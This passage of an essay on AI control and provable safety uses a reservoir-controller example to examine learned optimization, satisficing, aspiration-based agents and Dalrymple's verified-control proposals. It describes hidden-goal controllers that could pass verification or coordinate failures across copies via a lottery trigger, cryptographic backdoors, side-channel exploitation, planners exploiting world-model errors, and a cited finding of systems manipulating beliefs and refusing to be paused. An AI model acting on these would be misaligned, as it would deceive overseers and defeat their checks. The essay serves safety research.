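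No useful bound follows in that case. The ratio still holds if p and a describe the output of the training process, but nobody knows p for that process. If training always produces a planner that drains the river, and the planner always passes, then p and a are both 1 and the bar has no effect on which policy is chosen.

Best-of-k selection lies between random sampling and full training. Engineers draw k policies from a trusted distribution and keep the best performer. If each draw has probability p of being dangerous, the chance that any of the k is dangerous is at most kp. With p = 0.0001 and k = 100, the risk is at most 1%. With k = 10,000, the bound reaches 100% and gives no information. Training can go much further, because it can build a policy that random draws from any trusted source would practically never produce.

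Stopping training as soon as a network reaches 95% would limit the pressure from training, but it would not bound the policy, since the network may have reached 95% by learning to search.

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Evan Hubinger and colleagues examined whether the policy learns to search. They measured optimization power in bits, where one bit halves the space of remaining policies. Guaranteeing a minimum level of performance always requires some minimum number of bits. For the reservoir, finding a policy in a set that makes up a fraction a of the base distribution takes log₂(1/a) bits, which is about 2.3 bits when a fifth of the policies pass and about 10 bits when one in a thousand does.

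A performance bar sets a minimum amount of optimization but doesn't determine where that optimization happens. Training can do all of it in advance by tuning a set of fixed rules, or it can produce a policy that does some of the optimization itself each time it acts.

Hubinger and colleagues used a toy model to show when the second arrangement pays. An environment has N different situations, and each needs its own policy. Training has a budget of B bits. Producing a policy that can do x bits of search in each situation uses up f(x) of them, and training has to spread the rest over all N situations. The total optimization available in each situation is

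(B − f(x)) / N + x

Suppose the budget is 1,000 bits and a policy that can do 10 bits of search uses 500 of them. If the reservoir has only 10 kinds of month, fixed habits get 1,000/10 = 100 bits for each, while the searching policy gets 500/10 + 10 = 60, so fixed habits do better. With 1,000 kinds of month, fixed habits get 1 bit each and the searching policy gets 10.5. The two are equal at 50 kinds of month. This calculation doesn't depend on the performance bar, so two towns with the same bar could end up with different kinds of controller because one has more varied weather.

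The paper lists further conditions that make learned search more likely:

- The training process favors compact policies. A program that can solve any maze may be shorter than a list of all the turns in one long maze.
- The network is large and flexible enough to represent a search procedure.
- The network has memory, so it can store intermediate results and continue a calculation over several steps.
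- The task involves predicting people, who often plan. A system that can reason about their planning can probably reuse the same machinery to plan for itself.

Other conditions make learned search less likely. A penalty on running time favors computing answers during training rather than searching for them at run time. A model that stores a separate answer for every input cannot be an optimizer. Gradual training methods may also fail to find a search procedure, because each small change to the network has to bring some improvement and half a search procedure is often useless. Hubinger and colleagues suggested using narrow tasks to reduce the chance of learned search.

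Verified control could either discourage or encourage policies that contain optimizers. Running a reservoir is a narrow task, and a controller that must respond quickly has little time to search. But small networks are easier to verify than large ones, and a tight size limit rewards compact policies, which can favor optimizers. These are theoretical expectations from 2019, which Hubinger and colleagues applied mainly to systems more advanced than those of the time.

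### A ceiling as well as a floor

If planners can pass a low bar and only planners can pass a high one, a natural fix is to also reject policies that perform too well, as Armstrong's doubly bounded satisficer does. With limits of 95% and 97%, the simple rule passes at 96% and the planner fails at 99.9%.

But the ceiling limits only the planner's score, so the planner can pass without changing how it searches. If it finds the best schedule and then withholds 4% of each delivery, it meets about 95.9% of demand. It still compares thousands of schedules every morning, and it takes at least as much water from the river as before. A planner that looks for schedules with an expected supply close to 96% would also pass, and it might keep the reservoir full because stored water makes the target easier to hit.

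Adding a ceiling weakens the selection bound, because it shrinks the acceptable set and so reduces a. The true risk falls only if the ceiling removes a larger share of the dangerous policies than of the harmless ones. That could happen if the candidates were produced without regard to the ceiling, because a very high score may then be a sign of search. Once engineers train candidates to score between the two limits, the score is no longer a sign of search.

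Designers can also cap the reward during training. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) examined agents in a small simulated world that receive a reward for completing a task, plus a capped reward for keeping artificial needs satisfied. An agent that never completes the task can earn at most 0.75 in total, even if it tampers with the reward. In the layouts checked, completing the task could earn more than that, so the best policy always completes it. Agents still failed to complete the task in 1,749 recorded episodes, and the highest discounted return among these was −0.535, far below 0.75. Knowing what the best policy does was therefore not enough to predict what an agent would do, which is a problem for any plan to control the kind of policy by shaping the reward.

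### Aspirations in place of an objective

SatisfIA, a project led by Jobst Heitzig at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, goes further and gives the agent no objective to increase. Designers instead give it desired ranges, called aspirations. In the project's example, a system that manages the climate must keep warming between zero and two degrees without reducing global GDP. Heitzig's team distinguishes this from satisficing, in which more is still better but the agent stops early.

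The planning algorithm of Dima and colleagues, which comes from this project, can express something very close to the acceptable set. For the reservoir, the aspiration would be that the expected share of demand met is between 95% and 100% and the probability of a violation is at most 0.001. If the aspiration is feasible, the algorithm produces a policy that meets both conditions. Dima and colleagues suggest that such aspirations could be useful for provably safe AI. However, their guarantee assumes one finite model with known probabilities and a fully visible state, while guaranteed-safe AI requires a set of models.

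With a single quantity to control, the algorithm first calculates the lowest and highest expected totals still possible after each action. The agent then picks a candidate action by any criterion, such as caution. If that action can still lead to the target total, the agent takes it. Otherwise, it chooses randomly between that action and one that misses the target in the other direction. Suppose the target is 96% and the cautious action can lead to 94% at most. If another action leads to at least 98%, the agent tosses a fair coin between them and can expect 96%. Afterwards, it updates its target and repeats the procedure.

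To find the highest and lowest possible totals, however, the algorithm has to work out the policies that maximize and minimize the total. With several quantities, it looks for a larger group of reference policies, finding each one by choosing the highest-scoring action in every state. The agent's behavior is not maximizing, but the calculation behind it includes several complete optimizations. In terms of internal search, this controller is much more like the thirsty planner than the simple rule.

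The design can reduce side effects through the free choice of action. Dima and colleagues propose several criteria for that choice, including how far the agent departs from a default policy, such as one learned from human operators, and how unpredictable the agent could make its surroundings if it failed or tried to cause disorder. They advise against minimizing any of these criteria outright, and instead make actions with better scores more likely. If the default operators left water in the river, a reservoir controller with this design would tend to leave some too. That benefit depends on the criteria and the default policy, and an aspiration alone would not provide it.

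The algorithm also gradually narrows its aspirations. An agent that starts with only a floor can therefore acquire a ceiling, and it avoids maximizing in more situations than an ordinary satisficer would. The narrowing again restricts the totals the agent aims for but doesn't affect how it calculates them.

Heitzig's group has also tried to train agents to behave this way. *Aspiration-based Q-learning* adapted standard reinforcement learning methods to agents that aim for a particular expected gain. Early results were promising in bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among a few options with unknown payoffs. The learning algorithms later had problems, so the project concentrated on planning with a known model.

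More recent work from the group gives the AI system an objective again. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) proposes a system that softly maximizes human power, measured as people's ability to achieve a wide variety of goals. Soft maximization makes higher-scoring actions more likely without always choosing the top one. The paper tests the idea in a small grid world and calls for independent red-teaming and trials in large, safety-critical environments. It also finds incentives that people may not want, including manipulating human beliefs and sometimes refusing to be paused. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) reports the same incentives but adds that it is unclear whether they are undesirable, because they arise only when they increase the measure of human power. Soft maximization makes the system's choices less extreme,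 but the system still searches for them by ranking its options by a score.

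## What does a proof about behavior rule out, whatever runs inside?

A low performance bar allows policies that contain optimizers, and a high bar may favor them. Supporters of verified control can reply that what runs inside a controller does not matter once engineers have proved how it will behave.

### Dalrymple's answer to inner misalignment

Inner misalignment means that a trained network pursues a goal other than the one its designers rewarded. Suppose the engineers reward a network for meeting the town's demand, but it learns to keep the reservoir full. In ordinary months both goals lead to the same actions, so the engineers can't tell from tests which one it learned. In a flood, the network keeps filling the reservoir past 90%.

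Dalrymple, writing as davidad, addressed this worry in the comments under the Open Agency Architecture post. He argued that inner misalignment is one explanation of why a capable system might behave badly in situations unlike its training, and that the bad behavior causes the harm. Model checking is an automated way of proving that a system has some property in all its possible states. It could rule out the bad behavior entirely, relative to the formal specification, whether the cause is a goal that generalized badly or a network that behaves well only during tests. A proof that covers floods rules out a network that overfills the reservoir, even if the cause is a rounding error.

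The reply does not require doubting that networks learn to optimize. In another discussion, davidad complained that readers could easily miss a post's main message, that there is strong empirical evidence that mesa-optimizers exist in practice.

The related post *Reframing inner alignment* (davidad, 2022) replaces the question of what a network's goal is with two others: whether people can find a function that scores policies so that nearly optimal ones are desirable, and whether they can find a policy that scores that well. If the function scores the complete policy, including what it does in rare situations, the network that overfills the reservoir in a flood already has a low score, so nobody has to diagnose its goal.

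Testing cannot replace such a proof, because it covers only some situations. *A list of core AI safety problems*, a 2023 post by Dalrymple, explains that a property can hold in the tested part of the state space and fail in the rest, and that only an argument about all states can exclude this. The post cites VNN-COMP, a competition for programs that prove properties of neural networks, as evidence that such arguments are possible. Dalrymple and colleagues mention an extreme case, in which someone gives a network a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to detect without knowing the trigger. Engineers could test the network for years without hitting the trigger, but a sound proof about all inputs has to cover it, because the trigger is one of those inputs.

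### Same map, same guarantee

The argument is valid because of how a world model assigns probabilities. Write hₜ for everything that has happened up to step t, aₜ for the controller's action, and xₜ₊₁ for what the world does next. In a world model m with known probabilities, the probability of one particular course of events is

P(course of events) = product over all steps t of π(aₜ | hₜ) × m(xₜ₊₁ | hₜ, aₜ)

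where the policy π uses only the part of hₜ that the controller has observed. Every factor comes either from the policy or from the world model, and no factor describes the computation that produced the action. To get the probability of a violation, one adds up the probabilities of all the courses of events that count as violations. Two controllers that map the same observations to the same actions therefore have the same probability of a violation in every world model. They have the same expected performance too.

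So a proof about the reservoir planner's behavior also holds for the lookup table that copies it, and vice versa. It would also cover a controller with a hidden goal of flooding the valley, as long as its actions matched the table's after every possible history. That goal could do no extra harm, because by assumption it never changes an action. If it does change one, the controller's map from histories to actions is different, and the verifier has to check the new map.

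The verifier still has to work through the network's arithmetic, because that arithmetic determines the map. This differs from interpretability, which is the attempt to understand what a network's parts do. One objection to relying on interpretability is that a useful network will always be larger than anyone's understanding of it. Dalrymple answered that a model checker works with the entire network, not only its most interpretable parts. People would need to understand the verifier, but not the network or the details of the proof. Kolly and Segerie say in *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, which Dalrymple proofread, that interpretability may not be essential for averting existential risks if model checking works as intended. Dalrymple still expected at least one stakeholder to want some interpretability.

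### A certificate, step by step

*A list of core AI safety problems* mentions the reach-avoid supermartingale as one kind of certificate. A supermartingale is a quantity whose expected next value is never higher than its present value. "Reach-avoid" means reaching a goal while avoiding unsafe states. A simpler version that deals only with avoidance is enough to show how such proofs work.

It uses a function V that gives every state of the world a danger score. V must meet three conditions:

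- V is never negative.
- V is at least 1 in every unsafe state.
- In every safe state, the controller's action leaves the expected value of V one step later at most c above its present value.

It follows that

P(violation within T steps) ≤ V(start) + cT

To see why, suppose we stop the process at the first violation, so that V keeps its value from then on. Each step before the violation raises the expected value of V by at most c, so after T steps the expected value is at most V(start) + cT.

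Let P be the probability of a violation by then. V stopped at 1 or more in runs with a violation and is at least 0 in all other runs, so its expected value is at least P × 1 + (1 − P) × 0, which is P. That expected value is also at most V(start) + cT, so P is at most V(start) + cT.

With V(start) = 0.001, c = 0.000001 and T = 10,000, the bound is 0.001 + 0.01 = 0.011, or 1.1%. A controller that acts once a minute takes about 10,000 steps in a week, the time limit Kolly and Segerie give as an example for a high-level policy. Over ten weeks the bound grows to about 10%, and after a million steps it exceeds 1, so it gives no information. If c is zero, the bound stays at V(start) for any length of time.

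The reservoir controller takes 30 daily steps and must keep the probability of a violation at or below 0.001. A certificate with V(start) = 0.0004 and c = 0.00002 would just meet this limit, since 0.0004 + 30 × 0.00002 = 0.001.

The third condition takes the most work to check. Suppose the level is 20%, where V is 0.05, and the controller opens the intake halfway. In one model of rainfall and demand, tomorrow's level has a 98% chance of being one where V is 0.03 and a 2% chance of being one where V is 0.9. The expected value of V is 0.98 × 0.03 + 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.0474, which is below 0.05002, so this state passes in this model. The calculation is the same whether the controller looked up "halfway" in a table or simulated thousands of schedules to find it.

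A planner with memory may act differently on two days with the same water level. The verifier then has to either check every action the planner could take at that level or treat the contents of its memory as part of the state.

When the engineers consider a set of models, the condition has to hold at each state under whichever model is worst there. The bound then holds even if the weather follows one model on Monday and another on Tuesday.

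Water levels vary continuously, so no program can check them one at a time. A reader of Dalrymple's list doubted that model checking could work even in principle for large systems. The reader thought existing tools first query the network and build a finite table of states, and any such table either misses cases or merges them. Dalrymple replied that a finite calculation can still give a sound bound for a continuous model, and named interval MDP abstraction, which replaces exact probabilities with ranges. For the reservoir, a verifier could divide the levels between 10% and 90% into 80 bands and calculate, for each band, the largest expected rise in V from any level inside it.

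Wide bands reduce computing time but loosen the bound. If the true risk is 0.0005 and the calculation shows only that it is below 0.004, the controller fails a test it should have passed. Dalrymple called such a failure "a flop rather than a foom", meaning the project loses a controller instead of releasing a dangerous one.

Finding a suitable V may be much harder than checking it. The same post suggests that V could itself be a neural network, and that powerful AI could guide the search for a proof. This adds more optimization, but an optimizer that proposes a bad V cannot make a false inequality true. davidad applies this principle generally, preferring algorithms that rely on clever heuristics for speed but not for correctness. An example is branch-and-bound, which splits a problem into pieces and discards each piece once a bound settles it.

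### An optimizer inside a provably safe controller

Engineers can also put an optimizer into a verified controller on purpose. In 2014, the control theorists Aaron Ames, Jessy Grizzle and Paulo Tabuada presented such a design for adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at the driver's chosen speed unless there is a slower car ahead.

The safety rule requires the gap to the car ahead, in metres, to be at least 1.8 times the following car's speed in metres per second. At 30 metres per second (108 km/h), the gap must be at least 54 metres, and any distance beyond that is the safety margin. The controller may let the margin shrink, but the maximum rate is proportional to the margin left. If the limit is half the remaining margin per second, a 20-metre margin may shrink at up to 10 metres per second and a 2-metre margin at up to 1 metre per second. The margin therefore never falls below zero.

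Within this limit, the controller repeatedly searches internally for an engine or brake force by solving a small optimization problem called a quadratic program. It picks the force that minimizes a combination of the force used and the car's failure to approach the chosen speed.

But the safety proof relies only on the limit, not on the cost. An engineer could replace the cost with one that rewards fuel economy, or even driving close to the car ahead, and in the model the car would still keep a safe distance. The margin serves the same purpose here as V does in the certificate, but in a deterministic setting.

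The cruise controller looks only an instant ahead, while the reservoir planner looks ahead to the end of the month. The same construction works for the planner. In each state s, call an action permitted if

expected V after the action ≤ V(s) + c, in every world model

The planner can rank schedules by any score. Each morning, a separate check tests the first action of the top-ranked schedule, and if the action is not permitted, the controller takes a permitted one instead. This is a simple form of the real-time verification that Dalrymple's thesis describes.

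The bound V(start) + cT then holds for every way of choosing among permitted actions. Even a solver built to cause violations could not exceed it, but it could use the whole allowance of 0.001, while a cautious rule might use a tenth of it. A planner that gains water by taking risks also benefits from going close to the limit.

With this arrangement, the engineers also don't have to prove that the solver works. If it crashes or returns nonsense, the check rejects the result and the backup takes over. But they must prove that a permitted action exists in every state the system can reach. For example, a car cannot brake harder than its tyres allow, so the engineers have to build that limit into the safety margin.

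### What the guarantee depends on

The probability of the specified violations stays below ε if one of the world models is close enough to the truth, the proof is sound, and the engineers checked the whole controller they deploy.

For soundness, Dalrymple wants a formally verified program to check the certificates. Whatever verifies that program may need verifying too, but *A list of core AI safety problems* argues that this regress is finite, because people can verify a verification procedure by hand in an interactive theorem prover such as Lean.

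Checking the whole controller means checking everything that can affect its actions, including the solver or the filter around it, the backup policy, the software that connects them and the computer they run on. The formula for a course of events treats the controller's actions as its only influence on the world, which would be false if the reservoir program could exploit a software bug to send commands to other machines. Dalrymple's list therefore includes having a formally verified computing environment before anyone trains a model large enough to pose a serious accident risk. Dalrymple cites HACMS, a US military research programme on secure software, as proof that such isolation is possible, though it takes considerable engineering effort.

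The reply to inner misalignment is weaker for some kinds of verification. The updated version of Dalrymple's thesis accepts sound bounds, but also estimates that are certain to be correct only in the limit of unlimited computation, if they incorporate adversarial training. Suppose a network fails only when a month begins with one unusual combination of water level and river flow. If engineers stop a program that searches for bad starting conditions before it finds that combination, its estimate of the risk will be too low. A sound bound cannot be too low in this way, but with estimates it matters again whether something inside the network produces rare, well-hidden failures.

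Critics of Dalrymple's plan have mostly doubted that anyone can meet these conditions. The AI safety researcher Nate Soares, whom Kolly and Segerie quote, was skeptical that the technical hopes would work out but thought the plan might be feasible if they did. A reviewer of their post doubted that people could build a good enough simulation of the world, prove the relevant properties, or persuade governments and companies to pay the cost. The reviewer said that even a provably safe robot factory seemed implausible. These objections concern how often engineers will get a guarantee, which is a serious question at today's network sizes, but they don't cast doubt on the step from a sound proof to safe behavior.

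### Could a worst-case proof force a controller to be mild?

The commenter on davidad's proposal who wanted a proof about two strawberries on a plate also suggested that such proofs might do more than limit violations. People would build a world model with levels ranging from quantum chemistry to plates and interpret it conservatively as a large set of possible models. They would then look for a policy that provably succeeds with high probability in every model in the set.

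The hope is that any policy's hidden scheme will show up in at least one model in the set, so the policy fails in that model and has no proof. But the set must not be so pessimistic that it excludes every reasonable policy. If both are possible, the commenter argued, there should be a toy example in which the only policies that pass are doing "some new breed of optimization" that is somehow milder than both satisficing and meliorizing (accepting whatever improves on the current plan). According to the commenter, Dalrymple agreed that this should be possible and had it on a list of things to demonstrate.

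Worst-case proofs can either forbid or require extreme measures, depending on which models they cover. Suppose the reservoir's engineers add a model with heavier storms. To stay below 90% in that model, the planner may have to keep the reservoir at 75% instead of 88%, so it takes less water from the river. If the engineers instead add a model with longer droughts, every acceptable policy may have to store a lot of water in advance to stay above 10%, and the simple rule may fail while the planner passes.

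In the strawberry example, much of the mildness comes from the clause that forbids any other high-level effect. Dalrymple's later list also adds mildness by design rather than relying on the worst case alone to produce it. The score that the system maximizes would stop rising at a reasonable probability of success, such as 98%, which removes the pink-car AI's reason to pursue ever more certainty. The score would also penalize changes to the course of the world relative to what would have happened without powerful AI.

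A system could reduce that penalty by controlling people so that they behave as predicted. To prevent this, Dalrymple proposes representing human decisions in the world model as highly uncertain, without assigning probabilities to them. The most effective way to limit the worst-case change should then be to leave people alone. One reader asked how to define the change being penalized, given that any useful action has countless small effects on the future. Another offered other reasons for optimism but conceded that they did not directly answer the question.

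The commenter's suggestion also has a logical limit. A theorem about behavior applies equally to all controllers that map the same inputs to the same actions, so it cannot admit only those that compute their actions in a new way. It can guarantee at most that the actions are mild. If a mild planner passes, so do a lookup table that copies its actions and a ruthless planner behind a filter that always produces the same actions.

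In 2023, Kolly and Segerie knew of no simulation that used infra-Bayesianism, the mathematics Dalrymple favors for combining probabilities with worst cases. They proposed a toy version of the video game Super Mario as an early test. The reviewer who doubted the robot factory later urged the project to build minimal prototypes that address the main points of disagreement. The reviewer expected the prototypes to fail, but thought many people would be very surprised if one succeeded.

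## What does such a proof leave open when the controller searches?

A proof about behavior depends on its assumptions. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) credits formal verification with "a 100% guarantee given specified assumptions". At the reservoir, the engineers assume that their specification lists the harms that matter, that their world model is right about the rain, the river and the town's demand, and that the controller affects the world only through its valves. They also accept a small probability of violation and a proof that expires after 30 days. Problems with any of these can arise with the simple rule too, so the question for each is whether internal search makes it worse.

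### Effects nobody specified

The specification doesn't protect the river from either controller. The simple rule takes a fixed amount of water, but the planner takes any water that raises its score, even slightly. If draining the last tenth of the river raises the expected supply from 99.8% to 99.9%, the planner drains it.

Search makes this gap worse only for side effects that help the score. The pumps may keep the neighbors awake, but if noise doesn't affect the supply, the planner doesn't select for it any more than the rule does.

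The engineers can add a limit for the river, but they must also model the flow below the intake. The wording of the limit then matters more for a planner than for a rule. Suppose they require 40% of each month's flow to stay in the river. Stored water is worth most early in the month, so the planner may take all the flow for 18 days, as long as the reservoir has room, and none for the other 12. If the flow is steady, this meets the limit but leaves the riverbed dry for 18 days. A daily limit would prevent this.

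The clause from the strawberry example, that the policy has no other high-level effect, would save the engineers from guessing which effects to list. But it makes every large effect relevant to the specification, and Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to cover all relevant effects. If the model omits the fish, the clause does not protect them. A model learned from data could omit the fish without the engineers noticing. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of how such models fail, that a detail irrelevant to reward may still matter for safety.

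The clause also needs a baseline to measure effects against. *A list of core AI safety problems* uses what would happen if no powerful AI acted. For the town, that might be the previous human operators' schedule. If they drained the river in dry months, a planner that does the same would count as having no effect.

The engineers also have to separate the controller's effects from the weather's. davidad suggested scoring only the impact of the agent's own actions, at least for an initial period. The model must then predict how the river would have flowed without those actions in every drought the engineers consider. If they deliberately leave the model vague enough to allow several versions of the valley, even the simple rule may fail, because its modest intake kills the fish in one of them.

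In practice, clauses like this one, which rely on judgment rather than a precise definition, probably become a list of quantities with a limit on each. A longer list leaves the planner fewer ways to do better by making someone else worse off, but the planner will still use the ways that remain.

### When the world model is wrong

Call everything that has happened so far, together with the controller's next action, a situation. Suppose one of the engineers' models predicts reality correctly in every situation outside some set E. Until a run reaches E, the model and reality give every course of events the same probability. Violations that happen before a run reaches E therefore have a total probability of at most ε in reality, as they do in the model. Every other violation happens in a run that has reached E, so

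P(violation in reality) ≤ ε + P(reaching E)

The last term depends on the policy, so it can differ between the simple rule and the planner even though both have the same proof. Suppose the model assumes that the intake always works, but the real intake clogs with silt when it draws more than 80% of the river's flow. The simple rule draws a fixed amount, which exceeds 80% only if the river falls to a level it reaches in one month out of 100,000. The bound for the rule is 0.001 + 0.00001 = 0.00101, hardly more than the engineers accepted. The planner draws more than 80% whenever the river is low, say in one month out of five, so its bound is 0.001 + 0.2 = 0.201. The true figure may be lower, since a clogged intake does little harm when the reservoir is full.

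Dalrymple and colleagues give a similar calculation for a policy that provably meets its specification in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most δ at each of n steps, the policy meets the specification in reality with probability at least (1 − δ)ⁿ. With δ = 0.0001 and 30 daily steps, that is about 99.7%. But δ has to bound the model's error rate under the policy being used, so an error rate measured while the simple rule ran the reservoir would not apply to the planner.

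A planner that compares thousands of schedules and keeps the best one tends to pick schedules that look better in the model than they are. A safety check based on the same model does not correct this, because it passes schedules that should fail where the model understates a danger. Search does not favor every kind of model error, however. If the model exaggerated the risk from silt, the planner would avoid drawing heavily and might reach E less often than the rule.

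A planner can end up in E for two reasons. Its predictions may contain the same mistake as the verifier's, as with the silt. Or it may have learned something that the world model leaves out. Suppose a network trained on years of real data has learned that the level sensor sticks at 88% in frost, while the world model assumes a perfect sensor. If the network's score depends on the sensor reading, it could overfill the reservoir on frosty days without losing points.

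davidad's early architecture addresses such extra knowledge by making the formal world model the central optimizer's only source of information. The optimizer then has no private knowledge to exploit, but it shares every mistake with the verifier. Dalrymple's later scheme starts from a large pre-trained model, which could bring outside knowledge with it.

Uniform accuracy would protect against both. If the model's probability for any next event is never off by more than δ, in any situation, then over 30 steps

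P(violation in reality) ≤ ε + 30δ

for every policy, however hard it searches. To keep the total below 0.002, δ must be at most about 0.00003, including in situations nobody has ever observed.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves a related result about performance. A model is exploitable if it ranks one policy above another that actually performs better. In a finite environment with discounted rewards, every model is exploitable unless it ranks all policies correctly, or all policies have the same value either in the model or in reality. Settling for a "good enough" policy, one within a fixed distance of the best, does not prevent this.

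The size of these reversals depends on the horizon, which is the number of days over which rewards count. Suppose each day's reward lies between 0 and 1, and the engineers tolerate reversals worth up to one full day's reward. The paper's formula for the longest safe horizon then simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ days. With δ = 1% that is 11 days, and with δ = 0.01% it is 101 days. A 30-day horizon requires δ of about 0.12%. The theorem shows that a badly ranked pair of policies exists, but not that a planner will find it.

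### Do planners find the errors?

In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) measured how a planner's success rate changes as it searches for longer. The planner used a neural network as its world model to steer an agent through a door between two rooms. In each round, it sampled 300 action sequences, kept the 30 with the best predicted results, and sampled new ones near those. Tian and colleagues executed the plan after every round on 148 problems. The success rate reached 56% after 11 rounds and then fell to 39% after 30, although the predicted result kept improving. After a 60-round search, the success rate was 28%.

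They traced the failures to the training data, in which each action moved the agent twice as far in the pictures as in the stored positions. The network learned from both and underestimated how far an action would carry the agent, yet its overall prediction error looked normal. The planner exploited the underestimate by choosing actions that were too large. Once the researchers corrected the positions and retrained the network, 82% of the plans succeeded after 30 rounds.

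In seven of the 13 combinations of world model, task and planner tested, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, it failed on 8% or less.

The method of search also matters. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) compared two planners on 50 maze problems. One used the gradient of the predicted result to improve its actions step by step, and it found plans that looked good in the model but failed in the simulator. The other sampled many plans and showed almost no such gap. However, *Dream-MPC* (2026) reports only small differences between predicted and actual returns for a gradient-based planner on one pendulum task, which it attributes to a short planning horizon and replanning at every step.

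A model can also be accurate for existing policies and still mislead a planner. *PlayWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.88 between the success rates a learned model predicted for a wide range of robot policies and their real success rates. This is good evidence about the model's accuracy in the situations those policies reach, but a planner that selects actions by the model's score may reach other situations.

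Some learned models err mostly by being too optimistic, and a controller that searches for highly rated actions tends to select those errors. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave a released robot model 484 action sequences that had failed when executed, and it rated about 80% of them as successes. Training on both executed failures and successes cut this to 30–43% across four versions of the model. On a different set of tasks, the original model rated only 2.5% of failures as successes, but it also rated nearly all real successes as failures.

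Model errors matter even if the final controller does no planning, because training can exploit them too. In *HaWMPO*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained robot policies inside a learned world model and reduced the reward wherever a second network judged the imagined video unreliable. The average success rate rose from 48.7% to 63.7%. Two earlier methods that also trained inside a world model reached 56.8% and 60.9%, so training on flawed predictions helped, and reducing the reward for unreliable ones helped a little more.

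These experiments all used learned models and measured failed tasks rather than violations of a proved specification. Dalrymple and colleagues place black-box simulators at level 1 on a 0-to-5 scale of world models. Engineers who write and audit a model of one reservoir should do better. Still, the error in the two-room task was a factor of two in a measurement. People make that mistake too, and the usual test did not reveal it.

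### An allowance, not a forecast

The number ε = 0.001 is an upper limit on the probability of a violation, not a prediction of how often violations will happen. They may be far rarer with a cautious rule than with a planner that takes risks.

The limit also doesn't measure severity. A level of 9.9% for an hour and an empty reservoir both count as one violation. The certificate described earlier restricts the controller's actions only in safe states, so it permits any action once the level falls below 10%. The simple rule would keep refilling the reservoir, but a planner that scores only the demand it meets might keep supplying the town until the reservoir is empty.

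If 1,000 towns install the same controller, the proof limits the probability of a violation in each town, but not the probability that several towns have violations together. The table compares a planner whose violation probability equals the proof's limit with a rule whose probability is a tenth of it.

| Controller | How failures occur | Expected violations per month | Chance of at least one | Chance that all 1,000 fail |
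|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | Independently | 1 | 63% | Practically zero |
| Planner | All together | 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Simple rule | Independently | 0.1 | 9.5% | Practically zero |
| Simple rule | All together | 0.1 | 0.01% | 0.01% |

For the planner, a 0.1% chance each month that every town fails at once adds up to about 11% over ten years. Whether the failures are independent depends on what the towns share, such as regional weather or a mistake in the world model. Copies of the simple rule share these things too. Hand-written rules from different teams would differ, but separately built planners with the same model and score will tend to find the same schedule, with the same mistake.

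A controller with a hidden goal could also arrange to fail at the same time as its copies. For example, each copy could cause a violation only in months when a public lottery produces a one-in-1,000 pattern. Each would stay within its allowance, but all 1,000 would fail in the same month. A rule with two water levels is too simple to contain such a trigger.

Dalrymple and colleagues note that if two redundant components each fail with probability 1/n, both fail with probability 1/n² only if their failures are independent. A backup planner that uses the same world model may therefore add little protection. The engineers could instead lower each controller's limit to one in a million. The probability that any of the 1,000 controllers commits a violation would then be at most 0.001 per month, whether or not their failures are independent. However, the controllers might meet less of the demand.

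### Day 31

The planner stores extra water early in the month. In the last week, doing so no longer raises its score, because the score counts only the demand it meets within 30 days. A schedule that leaves the reservoir at 11% scores as well as one that leaves it at 60%, and if the score subtracts even a small amount for pumping water in, the 11% schedule scores higher. The period covered by the proof ends without a violation, but the next month starts so close to the limit that perhaps no policy can pass verification. The simple rule ignores the date, so it refills the reservoir on day 29 just as it would on day 5.

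*A list of core AI safety problems* argues that a time limit weakens the planner's incentive to seek power, since any power gained has to be useful before the deadline. But the deadline also removes the planner's reason to leave the reservoir in good condition.

In the earlier certificate, the danger score V had to be at most 0.0004 at the start of the month. If the engineers also specify this limit for the end of the month, the next proof can begin where the last one stopped. The added condition covers the water level, but not pump wear or silt in the riverbed, and it doesn't stop any program the controller has left running.

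### The controller's own computation

World models usually describe the reservoir but not the computer that controls it. *Containment Verification* (2026), which proves limits on the actions of AI agents, leaves concurrency, side channels, timing and hardware behavior out of its formal model. (A side channel is an unintended path for information, such as a program's power use.) The paper calls this a standard limitation of formal verification and compares it to the proof for the seL4 operating system kernel, which excludes hardware faults.

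Timing is a larger problem for a controller that searches. The simple rule takes the same negligible time every morning, but the planner may need the most time when few schedules are safe, which is also when a late decision does the most harm. Wang and colleagues list carrying out a sound plan too late as one of the ways a system can fail. The engineers can set a deadline after which the backup policy takes over, but the proof must cover that switch.

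A planner that searches only within a world model containing no computer cannot plan to exploit its own hardware. A network with knowledge from outside the model might exploit it, and so might a network that trained on the real machine and happened to benefit from one of the machine's quirks. Dalrymple's list proposes deterministic execution, so that nothing outside can influence the computation through a side channel, and a limit on how complex a plan may be when it leaves the secure system.

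### How far do the replies go?

One reply is to verify the controller against many models. The certificate then holds under the worst model in each situation, so E shrinks to the situations in which no model matches reality.

Search can still exploit a mistake that all the models share. Tian and colleagues tried an ensemble of five networks on the two-room task and penalized plans on which the networks disagreed. Success rose from 39% to 61%, still well below the 82% reached with corrected data. More data may not fix a shared mistake. *Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) analyzes agents whose set of possible models does not contain the true one. Such an agent settles on whichever model best fits the data its own actions produce, and it can keep acting badly because that data seems to justify those actions.

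Conservative modeling gives a stronger guarantee when the engineers can identify where their model may be wrong. They can define a set D of these doubtful situations and count reaching any of them as a violation. If D contains all of E, the model is correct until a run reaches D, so the total probability of a real violation or of reaching D is at most ε. The extra term disappears, even for a planner that would otherwise steer the system straight into E. Dalrymple and colleagues propose this for physics-based models, with a specification that forbids moving the system outside the domain where the theory is known to be accurate.

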